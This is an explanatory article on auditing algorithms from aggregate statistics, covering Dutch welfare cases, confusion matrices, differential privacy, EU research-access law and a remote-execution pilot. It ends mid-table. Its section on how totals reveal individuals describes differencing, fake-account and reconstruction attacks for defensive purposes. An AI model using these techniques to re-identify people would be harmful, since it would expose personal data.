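# Auditing algorithmic systems from aggregate outputs, without access to individual records

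## What an aggregate-only audit is, and why even totals are protected

An algorithm audit examines an automated system, usually to find out how often it makes mistakes or whether it treats some groups of people worse than others. An external auditor, a person or body outside the organisation that runs the system, often cannot see the system's records, which are rows of data that each describe one person, decision, ad impression or conversation. The organisation instead provides aggregates, which are numbers computed over many records, such as counts, sums, rates or averages. A request for an aggregate is called a query. In an aggregate-only audit, the auditor must judge the system from the answers to queries.

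A Dutch case illustrates that judgement. DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, gave a grant to students living away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to pick out those who might be claiming it improperly. The profile scored each student on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, but not on origin. After press reports about students with a migration background, DUO brought in the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The bias test in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used tables from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. Each table covered one group of students, such as everyone in the top risk category, and gave the numbers of Dutch, other European and non-European origin. The auditors requested tables for 1,401 groups, drawn from more than 300,000 students. Statistics Netherlands released figures only for groups of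 more than ten people and rounded the counts to tens.

That was enough for a clear answer. Of the 248,650 grant recipients in February 2014, 22.0% had a non-European migration background, but in the highest risk category the share was 43.5%. Students with this background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be placed in one of the two high-risk categories. DUO's staff then chose by hand whom to visit at home, and at that stage the ratio was 6.2. According to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, the government had apologised in March 2024, before the tables arrived, and announced a EUR 61 million compensation plan that year. In a letter to parliament in April 2026, the education ministry again described the checks as indirect discrimination (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026).

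Algorithm Audit could not tell whether students with a migration background in fact misused the grant more often. DUO had found misuse mostly where its own skewed process had led it to look, and the random samples were too small to settle the question. The audit also did not rely on aggregates alone, because DUO supplied data of its own that the algorithm had processed, and only the students' origin came as totals.

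### The confusion matrix and its measures

The DUO tables count decisions by group. To judge mistakes as well, an auditor needs to know whether each student was actually breaking the rules. Each person then falls into one of four cells, and the four counts form a confusion matrix. The invented figures below cover two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, broke the rules (true positives) | 120 | 240 |
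| Flagged, kept the rules (false positives) | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, broke the rules (false negatives) | 80 | 60 |
| Not flagged, kept the rules (true negatives) | 720 | 540 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22.9% |
| Rule-breakers among the flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Rule-breakers among the unflagged | 10% | 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the "positive" decision, which in this example is the unwelcome one. The true positive rate is the share of actual rule-breakers whom the system flags (120 of 200 in group A), and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags (80 of 800). A risk score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out to be rule-breakers equally often in every group. If "flagged" and "not flagged" count as two score levels, the system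 in the table passes that test exactly. Yet an innocent person in group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

Well-known audits have used different measures from this table. According to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), the newsroom ProPublica compared true and false positive rates when it examined COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, while Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration to show racial bias in a healthcare algorithm.

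Selection rates require the least information, because nobody has to establish who was really guilty. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) used them in its 2022 study of the childcare benefits scandal, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. In 2014 the tax office's risk model selected 0.33% of benefit recipients of Dutch origin for a closer check, and 2.69% of those of foreign origin. The ratio of these rates is about 8.2. The study reports 8.39 because it uses an odds ratio, which divides the odds of being selected (selected over not selected) in one group by the odds in the other. The two ratios nearly agree for rare events, but they differ more when selection is common. For all forms of checking together, the rates were 21.38% for recipients of foreign origin and 11.03% for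 those of Dutch origin. The odds ratio is then 2.19 but the ratio of rates is only 1.94, so the study's phrase "2.19 times more often" overstates the gap somewhat.

Under Dutch equal-treatment law, these gaps were large enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, so the tax office had to show that it had not broken the law. A presumption is not proof. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a later report for the same institute, concluded that mathematical fairness methods are not good enough at demonstrating discrimination, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*.

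### Other routes into a system

Auditors can also send inputs to a system and examine its outputs. Each request is called a model query, and an auditor who can only make queries has black-box access. An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model itself, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Some auditors get individual records, as ProPublica did when it obtained COMPAS data through a public records request. Auditors may also use documents and internal evaluations, and researchers call this outside-the-box access.

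An auditor who can query a model can learn how the system would treat an invented applicant, but not who actually applied or what happened to them. Aggregates describe what happened to real people, but not which feature of the system caused it. Where neither is available, an auditor may be able to rebuild the model, as the French group La Quadrature du Net did in 2023. It had no records and could not query the family allowance fund's fraud model, so it ran made-up claimants through its own reconstruction.

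An audit that publishes only aggregate results may still have used individual records. Zaccour and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare investigation as one that relied solely on confusion matrices, compared across gender groups. The published tables are aggregates, but according to the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, its staff analysed data on each recipient, on site and on the tax office's laptops, and the main comparison was by origin.

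### Why organisations hold records back

Privacy law is the usual reason auditors cannot see individual records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which are among the traits most needed for a bias audit. It also requires data minimisation, so an organisation should share no more than the purpose requires. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for such sensitive data where detecting bias strictly requires it, though Holstege and colleagues say that how the two laws interact is unsettled.

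Sharing records also creates a security risk, because the second copy could leak too. Removing names does not eliminate this risk, since the remaining details often identify a person. Companies worry that records would reveal how a commercial product works, and agencies that look for fraud do not want claimants to learn what triggers a check.

These concerns are genuine, but they also suit the organisations being audited. Except in the few cases where auditors have a legal right of access, the audited organisation largely sets the terms. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can hand over poor data and take credit for openness while keeping disparities hidden.

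### How totals give people away

Totals look like a safe compromise. They are safer than records, but exact totals can still disclose what happened to one person.

Suppose a welfare agency answers two queries about a district. The first answer is that the system flagged 312 claimants, and the second is that it flagged 311 when anyone born on 4 March 1991 is left out. Someone who knows that exactly one claimant in the district has that birth date, and knows who it is, can subtract the counts and learn that the system flagged that claimant. If the second count had also been 312, they would have learned that the system had not flagged that claimant. This is called a differencing attack, and it works here even though both counts are in the hundreds and neither looks sensitive by itself.

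LinkedIn faced this problem with the statistics it offers advertisers. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking which articles are most popular with chief executives in India, and then with chief executives in India or at LinkedIn. Any difference between the answers comes from one person, LinkedIn's chief executive. An attacker may not need a second query. In an example from *PriPeARL* (2018), which describes an earlier LinkedIn system, an advertiser compares the daily reports on one campaign. If the ad gains a single click overnight and the counts for "title = CEO" and "company = LinkedIn" both rise by one, the advertiser can infer that LinkedIn's chief executive clicked it.

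With enough queries, an attacker can recover most of a database, not just one person's record. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved this in 2003 for a simple setting in which n people each have a secret 0 or 1 (such as whether they were flagged), and a curator answers questions of the form "how many 1s are there in this subset?" with an error of at most E. If the curator answers for every subset, the attacker can look for any list of 0s and 1s whose counts all lie within E of the published answers. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) restates their result that any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

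Among the people whose true value is 1 but whom the attacker's list records as 0, the true count of 1s is the size of the group, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people whose true value is 0 but whom the list records as 1, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people in total.

Asking about every subset is impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each extra person, so Dinur and Nissim proved a second version that needs far fewer queries. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) gives a form of it in which about n log n random queries on a database of n people are enough to destroy privacy, if the noise in each answer is well below √n. For 10,000 people, that is about 100,000 queries with errors well under 100. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*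 (2018) reports simulations of the attack on a database of 100 people, with random noise on every answer. The attack got more than 95% of the entries right after 1,150 queries and more than 99% after 2,050.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), drawing on earlier work, makes the fair objection that many different databases may fit the same set of statistics, so a reconstruction need not be unique. That is true when there are few statistics, but the theorem concerns cases where there are many. Algorithm Audit's request for 2014 covered 341 groups, so the DUO tables carried little risk of such a reconstruction. Rounding to tens would have been no defence against millions of random queries, because it shifts a count by at most five, while √n is about 500 for that year's 248,650 students. The danger in the DUO tables came from their small cells.

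### Thresholds and rounding

A suppression threshold is a minimum count below which the organisation withholds a cell. It prevents a table from showing a cell of one, but it doesn't stop someone from subtracting one large total from another, such as 311 from 312. It can also fail within a single table. If a row total is 60 and the two visible cells are 22 and 31, the hidden cell must be 7. Fake accounts can also defeat the threshold where anyone can open an account. *PriPeARL* describes an attacker who creates enough fake profiles matching the target to raise the count above the minimum, has them all click on the ad, and then subtracts them from the total. A higher threshold requires more fake profiles but doesn't prevent the attack.

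Rounding makes every cell less precise, whether large or small. Rounded to the nearest ten, 312 and 311 both become 310, which hides the difference between them. But 315 becomes 320 and 314 becomes 310, so an attacker can still detect the difference if the count happens to fall at a boundary, or if they can use fake accounts to push it towards one. Rounding also creates a milder problem for the honest auditor, whose cells no longer add up exactly to their totals.

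Both methods are easy to explain, and the reader of the table needs no mathematics, but nobody can say how much protection will be left after the next query.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy answers that complaint with a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows. The idea is to add random noise to each result, so that the result is almost as likely whether or not any one person's data is included. In symbols, a randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

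$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, any result is at most about 1.11 times as likely with a person's data as without it; at ε = 1, the factor is 2.72. A common looser version adds a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side. Facts about groups remain visible under this definition. If a system flags one group twice as often as another, the results still show that gap because it barely depends on any single person.

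The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. The organisation draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially on both sides, and adds it to the true answer. The spread of the noise is set by its scale,

$$b = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon},$$

where the sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the answer. For a count of people it is 1. Moving the centre of the distribution by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{1/b}$, which is $e^{\varepsilon}$, just as the definition demands.

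At ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, and the noise falls between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time. The welfare agency's 312 and 311 might be released as 305 and 322, and the difference between those reveals almost nothing about the claimant born on 4 March. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 15 useless. Zaccour and colleagues found that noisy confusion matrices were generally accurate enough for an audit unless the sample or ε was very small.

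A count's sensitivity is higher when one person can generate many records, as with ads, feeds and chatbots. If a member may have seen an ad up to 50 times, protecting that member in a count of impressions takes noise of scale 50/ε. LinkedIn's 2018 system avoided adding that much noise by protecting only single actions, so a member's whole history did not have the same protection as one click. The 2021 system protects everything a member did.

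A confusion matrix uses less of the privacy budget by comparison. Each person is counted in exactly one cell, so adding or removing someone changes one cell by 1, and the organisation can add noise of scale 1/ε to every cell and use only ε of the budget for the whole table.

Privacy losses from separate queries about the same people add up. If each of t answers satisfies ε-differential privacy, the total loss is at most tε. Organisations therefore set a ceiling on the total, called a privacy budget. With a budget of 1, an auditor can ask ten questions with noise of scale 10 in each answer, or a hundred with noise of scale 100. Tighter bounds exist for long series of queries. For Laplace noise, one that Rogers and colleagues use is $t\varepsilon^2/2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2t\ln(1/\delta)}$. It limits the total loss from a hundred queries at ε = 0.1 to about 5.8 instead of 10, if the organisation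 accepts a δ of one in a million.

Without a budget, the noise gives little protection, because anyone who repeats a query a hundred times and averages the answers reduces the noise tenfold. LinkedIn's engineers first dealt with this by computing the noise from the query and a secret key, so that the same query always got the same answer. But an attacker could still split a month in two at many different dates, add up each pair of answers and average the sums. To prevent this, the system built its answers from fixed blocks of time. The 2021 version tracks each analyst's budget and refuses further queries once it runs out. It assumes that analysts do not pool their results.

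Further calculation on a released answer, however, causes no further privacy loss. If a noisy table is almost equally likely with or without a given person, then so is anything computed from that table alone, because the calculation doesn't use the records again. LinkedIn relies on this when it reports negative and small counts as zero, so an auditor should ask whether a zero in such a table is real. An auditor also benefits from requesting one noisy confusion matrix per group, because they can then work out selection rates, both error rates and the gaps between groups with no further privacy loss. If they requested the same figures as separate queries, each query would use some of the privacy budget.

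## Getting access and running the queries

An auditor can request a confusion matrix for each group only if the organisation accepts requests. Many organisations instead publish figures they choose themselves. Arrangements for aggregate access differ in who chooses the questions, who computes the answers and what leaves the organisation's servers.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who computes the answers | What leaves |
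|---|---|---|---|
| Published tables | The organisation | The organisation | The same tables for everyone |
| Fixed periodic reports | Whoever negotiated the report, once | The organisation | Agreed figures on agreed dates |
| Platform computing environment | The researcher, within the data on offer | The researcher's code, on the platform's servers | Aggregated analysis |
| Remote execution | The auditor, if the organisation approves | The auditor's code, on the organisation's servers | Approved results, often with noise |

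Published tables cost the least, but an auditor can't combine categories that the organisation has reported separately. Suppose one table shows that half the people an algorithm flagged were women, and another shows that half were over 50. The share who were women over 50 could be anything from zero to a half, so an auditor who suspects that the system singles out older women can't check this from the tables.

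Fixed reports have the same gap, though they let an outsider follow a figure over time. For example, Meta regularly reports on its housing adverts to an outside reviewer under a settlement with the US government. Since the company knows in advance which figures count, it has a reason to improve those and neglect the rest.

The DUO audit doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table because Algorithm Audit chose the groups, but Statistics Netherlands, which had no stake in the result, computed the counts by origin. This arrangement works well when a statistics office already holds the group labels. But for a social media feed or a chatbot, usually only the company has the records.

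In a platform computing environment, the researcher works in a system that the company runs. TikTok's environment returns only aggregate results, and TikTok can monitor the work, so the company may learn what a researcher suspects long before publication. With remote execution, the auditor writes code elsewhere, using fake data, and submits it to run on the real records. A proposed variant would let auditors query a platform's relevance scores instead of its logs.

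Some companies also offer an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program send preset types of request. APIs work well when many people want the same thing. But OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* points out that if researchers had different questions, the company's engineers would constantly have to extend the interface. This objection is sound, although OpenMined, a non-profit, has an interest in the comparison because it develops software for remote execution.

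### The EU's access law

In all of these arrangements, the company can decline to take part unless a law or a court obliges it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is an attempt to create such an obligation. Its Article 40 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. As Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

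The obligation covers only services that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It doesn't cover a welfare agency's risk profiles or a bank's credit scores. Auditors of those systems still depend on an invitation, a regulator's powers or a public records request.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). They have until about the turn of the year to comply. ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission designated it as a search engine because it includes search functions and the DSA has no category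 for large AI services, as Bruns notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). It isn't clear to what extent a researcher's request could cover conversations that involve no search.

Article 40 provides two routes to data. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to data the company holds internally, such as logs of what its recommender showed to whom. Article 40(12) gives a wider group access to data that is publicly accessible on the service. The kind of audit described here normally needs the internal data, because public posts don't show who saw them or how the system ranked them.

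A regulator can vet only people who belong to a research organisation, such as a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also show that the data is necessary and that the research concerns a "systemic risk" in the EU or the measures against one. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights or elections, so an audit for discrimination can qualify. A newsroom like ProPublica probably could not be vetted, nor could a commercial audit firm. Journalists and campaigners may have a better chance of getting the public data, since Article 40(12) is also open to researchers from non-profit bodies.

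### How a request proceeds

The procedure for requesting internal data is set out in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules the Commission adopts under a law, which took effect on 29 October 2025. The researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most of the big American platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. The Irish regulator expects applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

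If the regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, trade secrets in particular. The company must then propose another way to meet the need. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, lists mediation as the next step, followed by agreements and then access, which the regulator can later withdraw.

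At this point, a company that objects to handing over records may well offer totals instead, or offer to run the researcher's code. An applicant should therefore work out beforehand which aggregates would answer the question, so they can tell whether the offer is good enough.

Demand was high before the route opened. In the Irish regulator's survey of 116 researchers, 103 planned to apply within the first year, and together they expected to submit 602 applications. The start was much slower. Some time after the Irish regulator published guidance in February 2026, Matheson reported that the regulator had not yet sent any reasoned requests. On 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the rules took effect, the Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*,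 2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, draw early lessons for other applicants from the rejection of their own request.

De Vreese and Tromble (2026), in *Moving targets, moving politics*, take a hopeful view of such delays. They argue that foot-dragging and legal resistance show that binding rules have begun to affect the platforms' power. This may be right, but slow vetting by regulators is a separate problem that would exist even if every platform cooperated.

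A more basic difficulty is that applicants must be specific about data they have never seen, as Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) points out. To find out whether a recommender treats two groups differently, an applicant has to guess whether the company records group membership, how long it keeps the log and what it calls the relevant column. The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, which helps if the catalogues are detailed.

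### X's compliance plan

The EU has gone further in enforcing access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for failing to give researchers access under Article 40(12). On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give access free of charge and change its terms of service so that they no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically from the site). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit of the changes.

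The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national regulators together, had advised in June that the plan was insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, see another reason for doubt in X's switch to a different auditor after an earlier DSA audit was critical. They also note that X has promised access to "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate".

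Their research shows why such a definition matters. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they ran controlled accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post the apps delivered. They then requested the same posts through the platforms' official research tools, the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API. Instagram's follower threshold alone excluded 49.35% of the posts users had seen. On TikTok, 17.7% to 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political content. TikTok's API returned only 32 of the 186 fields the platform sends to a web browser. The fields missing on the two platforms included moderation labels and signs that a post had been downranked.

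Those tools supply individual posts, but similar gaps would distort aggregates too. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 200 of them political, and 200 posts are missing from the data, 80 of them political. A query for the political share would return 15% (120 of 800), although 20% of the posts users saw were political. An auditor who had only that result would have no reason to suspect that posts were missing. Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps only because they had collected their own copy of what users saw. This is why X's promise on scraping is valuable, although X has not promised to refrain from blocking scrapers by technical means.

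### The dispute over what "data" means

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the word to aggregated, anonymised, quantitative and predefined datasets. The study examined ten submissions to the Commission's late-2024 consultation on the draft delegated act, together covering 15 of the 25 services then designated, and the data catalogues that platforms published from November 2025.

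The companies' positions differed. Booking.com and Amazon argued that "data" should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data at all. Meta argued that the law should not oblige a company to create new data, for example by building new logging tools. The catalogues also vary. Meta and Google link to existing datasets and APIs, TikTok, Amazon and Temu list mostly metrics, and Zalando offers the widest range, including documents on its experiments and on content moderation. Annabell's description is therefore more accurate about the general direction than about each company.

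The wording of the rules better supports the broad reading. Recital 11 of the delegated act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, lists examples including users' profile data and engagement histories, the results of A/B tests (experiments in which different users get different versions of a service) and internal documentation. Most of these are not predefined totals. A recital doesn't bind a company as an article does, so this may not settle the dispute. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) also favour a broad reading of the access rules.

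Annabell worries mainly about qualitative researchers, who may need to read posts or documents. Someone auditing from aggregates doesn't need raw data but does need to choose which aggregates to request. The DUO tables answered the question because Algorithm Audit had specified the groups, including each risk category. A ready-made total of checks per year would not have answered it, even if it had been free of noise and covered the same population. Meta's objection matters less for this kind of work than it may seem, because a new count over an existing log requires no new logging. It would matter if the audit needed a group label that the company had never recorded.

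### The Christchurch Call pilot

The law determines whether a researcher gets an answer, but someone has to produce it without exposing the records. The best-documented trial of remote execution on social media took place with volunteer companies in 2023, before Article 40(4) was in use.

It grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and online companies to remove terrorist and violent extremist content. New Zealand and France launched it after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The participants also promised to examine whether their algorithms steer people towards such material. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter started an initiative to build tools for outside research. According to *OpenMined*, the developer's entry in the British government's collection of AI assurance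 techniques, the first phase ended in November 2023 with the software running at the French video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Four external researchers took part.

Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the technical report. The procedure was roughly as follows.

1. The company loaded its data onto a server in its own computing environment. The server ran PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for remote execution. At Dailymotion the data linked each video's ID, title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows on public posts.

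2. The company also provided mock data, with the same columns as the real data but invented values. The researchers downloaded this and wrote their analysis in Python, a common programming language, without seeing a real row.

3. The researchers proposed a question and sent the code that would answer it, with an explanation. At Dailymotion, one question was whether the algorithm gave extra exposure to sexually suggestive videos.

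4. The company's staff read the proposal and decided whether to let it run.

5. PySyft ran the approved code on the real data. For the LinkedIn queries, the code used OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, to add noise to the answers. LinkedIn's data managers set the privacy budget, and PySyft enforced it automatically.

6. The researchers received the results. The rows stayed on the company's server.

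Mock data makes this practical because programmers need something to test their code on. However, the values are invented, so a researcher can learn from them that a column called "industry" exists, but not that it is blank for a third of members or that its meaning changed in March. Code that runs perfectly on the mock data can fail on the real data, or give a wrong answer without an error message. The pilot partly addressed this by having one researcher first collect descriptive statistics from both companies for the others to build on. If noise is added to the answers, collecting even these statistics uses up some of the privacy budget.

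### What the researchers found

At Dailymotion, the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. On average, then, a video in the top 10% got 27 times as many recommendations as one outside it. LinkedIn's algorithm distributed content more evenly.

This finding also shows what remote execution can do that published tables can't. To compute the figure, the code has to count the recommendations for each video, sort the videos by that count and add up the top tenth. It does this on the company's server and returns only the percentage. An auditor who received only total recommendations by category could not have calculated it.

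The comparison between the companies is harder to interpret. OpenDP explains that each row of the LinkedIn data represented the top-ranked post in a member's feed for one session. Lower-ranked posts were missing, so a type of post that always came second would not have appeared at all. Videos on Dailymotion can also attract viewers for years, whereas a LinkedIn post soon goes stale, so recommendations would probably be concentrated differently on the two sites even under the same algorithm. The gap in concentration therefore describes what people were shown, but doesn't establish that LinkedIn's algorithm is fairer.

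The researchers found that Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms did not disproportionately amplify the most suggestive videos (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). They compared each video's suggestiveness score with how much exposure the algorithms gave it. If many suggestive videos got low scores, the analysis would have missed them. The result also provides little evidence about the extremist material that had prompted the initiative.

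Logs like these record what the recommender showed users, but not what a different recommender would have shown them. For this reason, the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had proposed that outsiders study recommenders with the methods companies use internally, such as experiments on groups of users, according to its *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025). Auditors could in principle use remote execution to analyze the results of such experiments if the company loaded them onto the server.

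Noise was probably not the main limitation at LinkedIn. Suppose the company had allowed ε = 0.1 for a table of posts by industry and counted at most 100 sessions per member (both settings are invented). One member could then change the table by up to 100, so each cell would get Laplace noise of scale 1,000, and about 95% of the errors would be under 3,000. An error of 3,000 is 0.04% of the count for an industry with 7 million rows, but 30% for one with 10,000. Counts for small industries would therefore have been too noisy to use, but the broad pattern would have barely changed.

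### Is privacy still a barrier?

In its entry in the British collection, OpenMined draws the sweeping conclusion from the pilot that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems.

The claim about privacy is largely justified when the question concerns large groups. The researchers learned something about millions of recommendations without seeing anyone's individual records, and the noise limited what the answers could reveal about one person. Beers and Toner add that the companies avoided the lengthy legal review that sharing the data would have required. But the trial involved two willing companies and four researchers, and OpenMined said at the time that PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. Questions that need data from several organisations at once require additional technology,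 such as secure enclaves.

The claim is much weaker for intellectual property. If a platform gives paying advertisers' posts a large boost, a query can reveal it despite noise calibrated to one member, because the boost is a fact about the company. In the pilot, the company relied on its right to say no to protect such information.

That right let Dailymotion and LinkedIn refuse any question, and because they held both the records and the proposed code, they could have worked out the answer before deciding. There is no evidence that either did. But an outsider who sees only the approved results can't tell whether a company refused questions with embarrassing answers. The reassuring finding on suggestive videos would be more persuasive if Dailymotion had been unable to refuse the question.

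Remote execution therefore takes away a good excuse for refusing access, but companies can still refuse. Beers and Toner similarly argue that companies can no longer treat privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse, and that legislation should oblige them to cooperate with important research they would rather decline. Article 40(4) does this for the designated services by letting a regulator decide which projects go ahead. A company that receives a reasoned request can still ask for amendments, but it has to give reasons and offer an alternative. Combining the law with remote execution could help both sides, since the company would keep its records and the researcher would not need its goodwill.

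### Terms to settle beforehand

An auditor has the most bargaining power before the work starts, when the organisation still wants credit for agreeing to the audit. Whatever the legal basis for the audit, it is worth getting several things in writing then.

The auditor needs a data dictionary, a document that defines every column, its permitted values and what a blank means. It should also state which records the organisation has left out. For LinkedIn's data, the most important line would have been the one about the top-ranked post. The dictionary should be dated, and the organisation should have to report changes. Meta, for example, has altered its definition of publicly available content three times since it launched its research API, according to Bekavac and Palmieri.

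The agreement should fix the period the data covers. The auditor should propose the dates, because an organisation that picks them can choose the months after it repaired a fault. The auditor also needs to know when the system changed during the period, since an average over two versions may not describe either one. If outcomes take time to appear, as with loan defaults or reoffending, the period must end early enough for them to be known.

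The two sides have to agree on the total privacy budget (ε), whether it protects a person's whole history or only one action, and whether failed runs count against it. A query that crashes before it releases anything need not use any budget, but one that returns a useless table does. If several auditors share the data, the agreement should specify whether each has a separate budget, since the privacy losses add up if they compare results. Keeping part of the budget in reserve is wise because the first answers usually raise new questions.

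The right to publish should cover both unfavourable results and findings of no difference. An organisation may reasonably ask to check a draft for personal data or trade secrets, but without a deadline and a narrow list of grounds for objection, the check becomes a second veto. Vetted researchers under the DSA are in a stronger position because they have committed to making their results public.

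Finally, the auditor should ask for a log of every query that records the code, the date, the budget used, the answer, and whether the organisation approved the query and, if not, why. If the auditor can publish the log, readers can see whether a striking gap was the only one tested or the largest of sixty, and which queries the organisation refused.

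## Turning an audit question into counts and sums

With the terms agreed, the auditor has to write the queries. The choice of query matters a great deal, because a correct answer to the wrong one can look reassuring. Take an invented hospital whose software flags patients who may deteriorate, so that nurses check on them more often. The auditor wants to know whether it works equally well for two groups of patients, A and B. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, a single request is enough:

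```
SELECT patient_group, deteriorated, flagged, COUNT(*)
FROM admissions
GROUP BY patient_group, deteriorated, flagged;
```

The hospital returns eight counts, which make up one confusion matrix per group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, flagged | 630 | 66 |
| Deteriorated, not flagged | 270 | 54 |
| Did not deteriorate, flagged | 810 | 88 |
| Did not deteriorate, not flagged | 7,290 | 792 |
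| All patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Flagged patients get more care, so the concern is patients who deteriorate without being flagged. The software flagged 16.0% of group A and 15.4% of group B. An auditor who had requested only these selection rates would probably have stopped there. But the software caught 70% of the group A patients who deteriorated (630 of 900) and only 55% of those in group B (66 of 120). The false positive rate was 10% in both groups.

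The selection rates are close because two differences cancel out. Group B has a higher rate of deterioration (12%, against 10% in group A), but the software catches a smaller share of its cases. If it had caught 70% of cases in both groups, it would have flagged 17.2% of group B.

Only 120 patients in group B deteriorated, so the auditor should check how much of the gap could be chance. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

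$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{900} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{120}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.09.$$

The gap is therefore 15 points, give or take 9. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true gap could be as small as 6 points or as large as 24. Group B contributes about 90% of the variance under the square root, so more data on group A would barely narrow the interval. Any noise the hospital added to the counts would widen it.

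Auditors often reduce such a table to one number, and the choice of number can hide the problem. Zaccour and colleagues used three common ones in their simulations. The statistical parity difference, which compares selection rates, is 0.6 points for this table. The equal opportunity difference, which compares true positive rates, is 15 points. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and it is only 7.5 points because the false positive rates are equal. All three can be calculated from the same eight counts, so auditors have good reason to request the counts instead of a ready-made fairness score.

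Auditors can't always get outcome data, though. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had to rely on selection rates in one audit because it was refused outcome data on privacy grounds. At the hospital, an auditor without outcome data would have missed the entire gap.

### Which questions reduce to aggregates

The same approach works for most of the standard questions about bias and performance.

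| Question | What to request | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system select one group more often? | For each group: number of people, number selected | Selection rates and their ratio |
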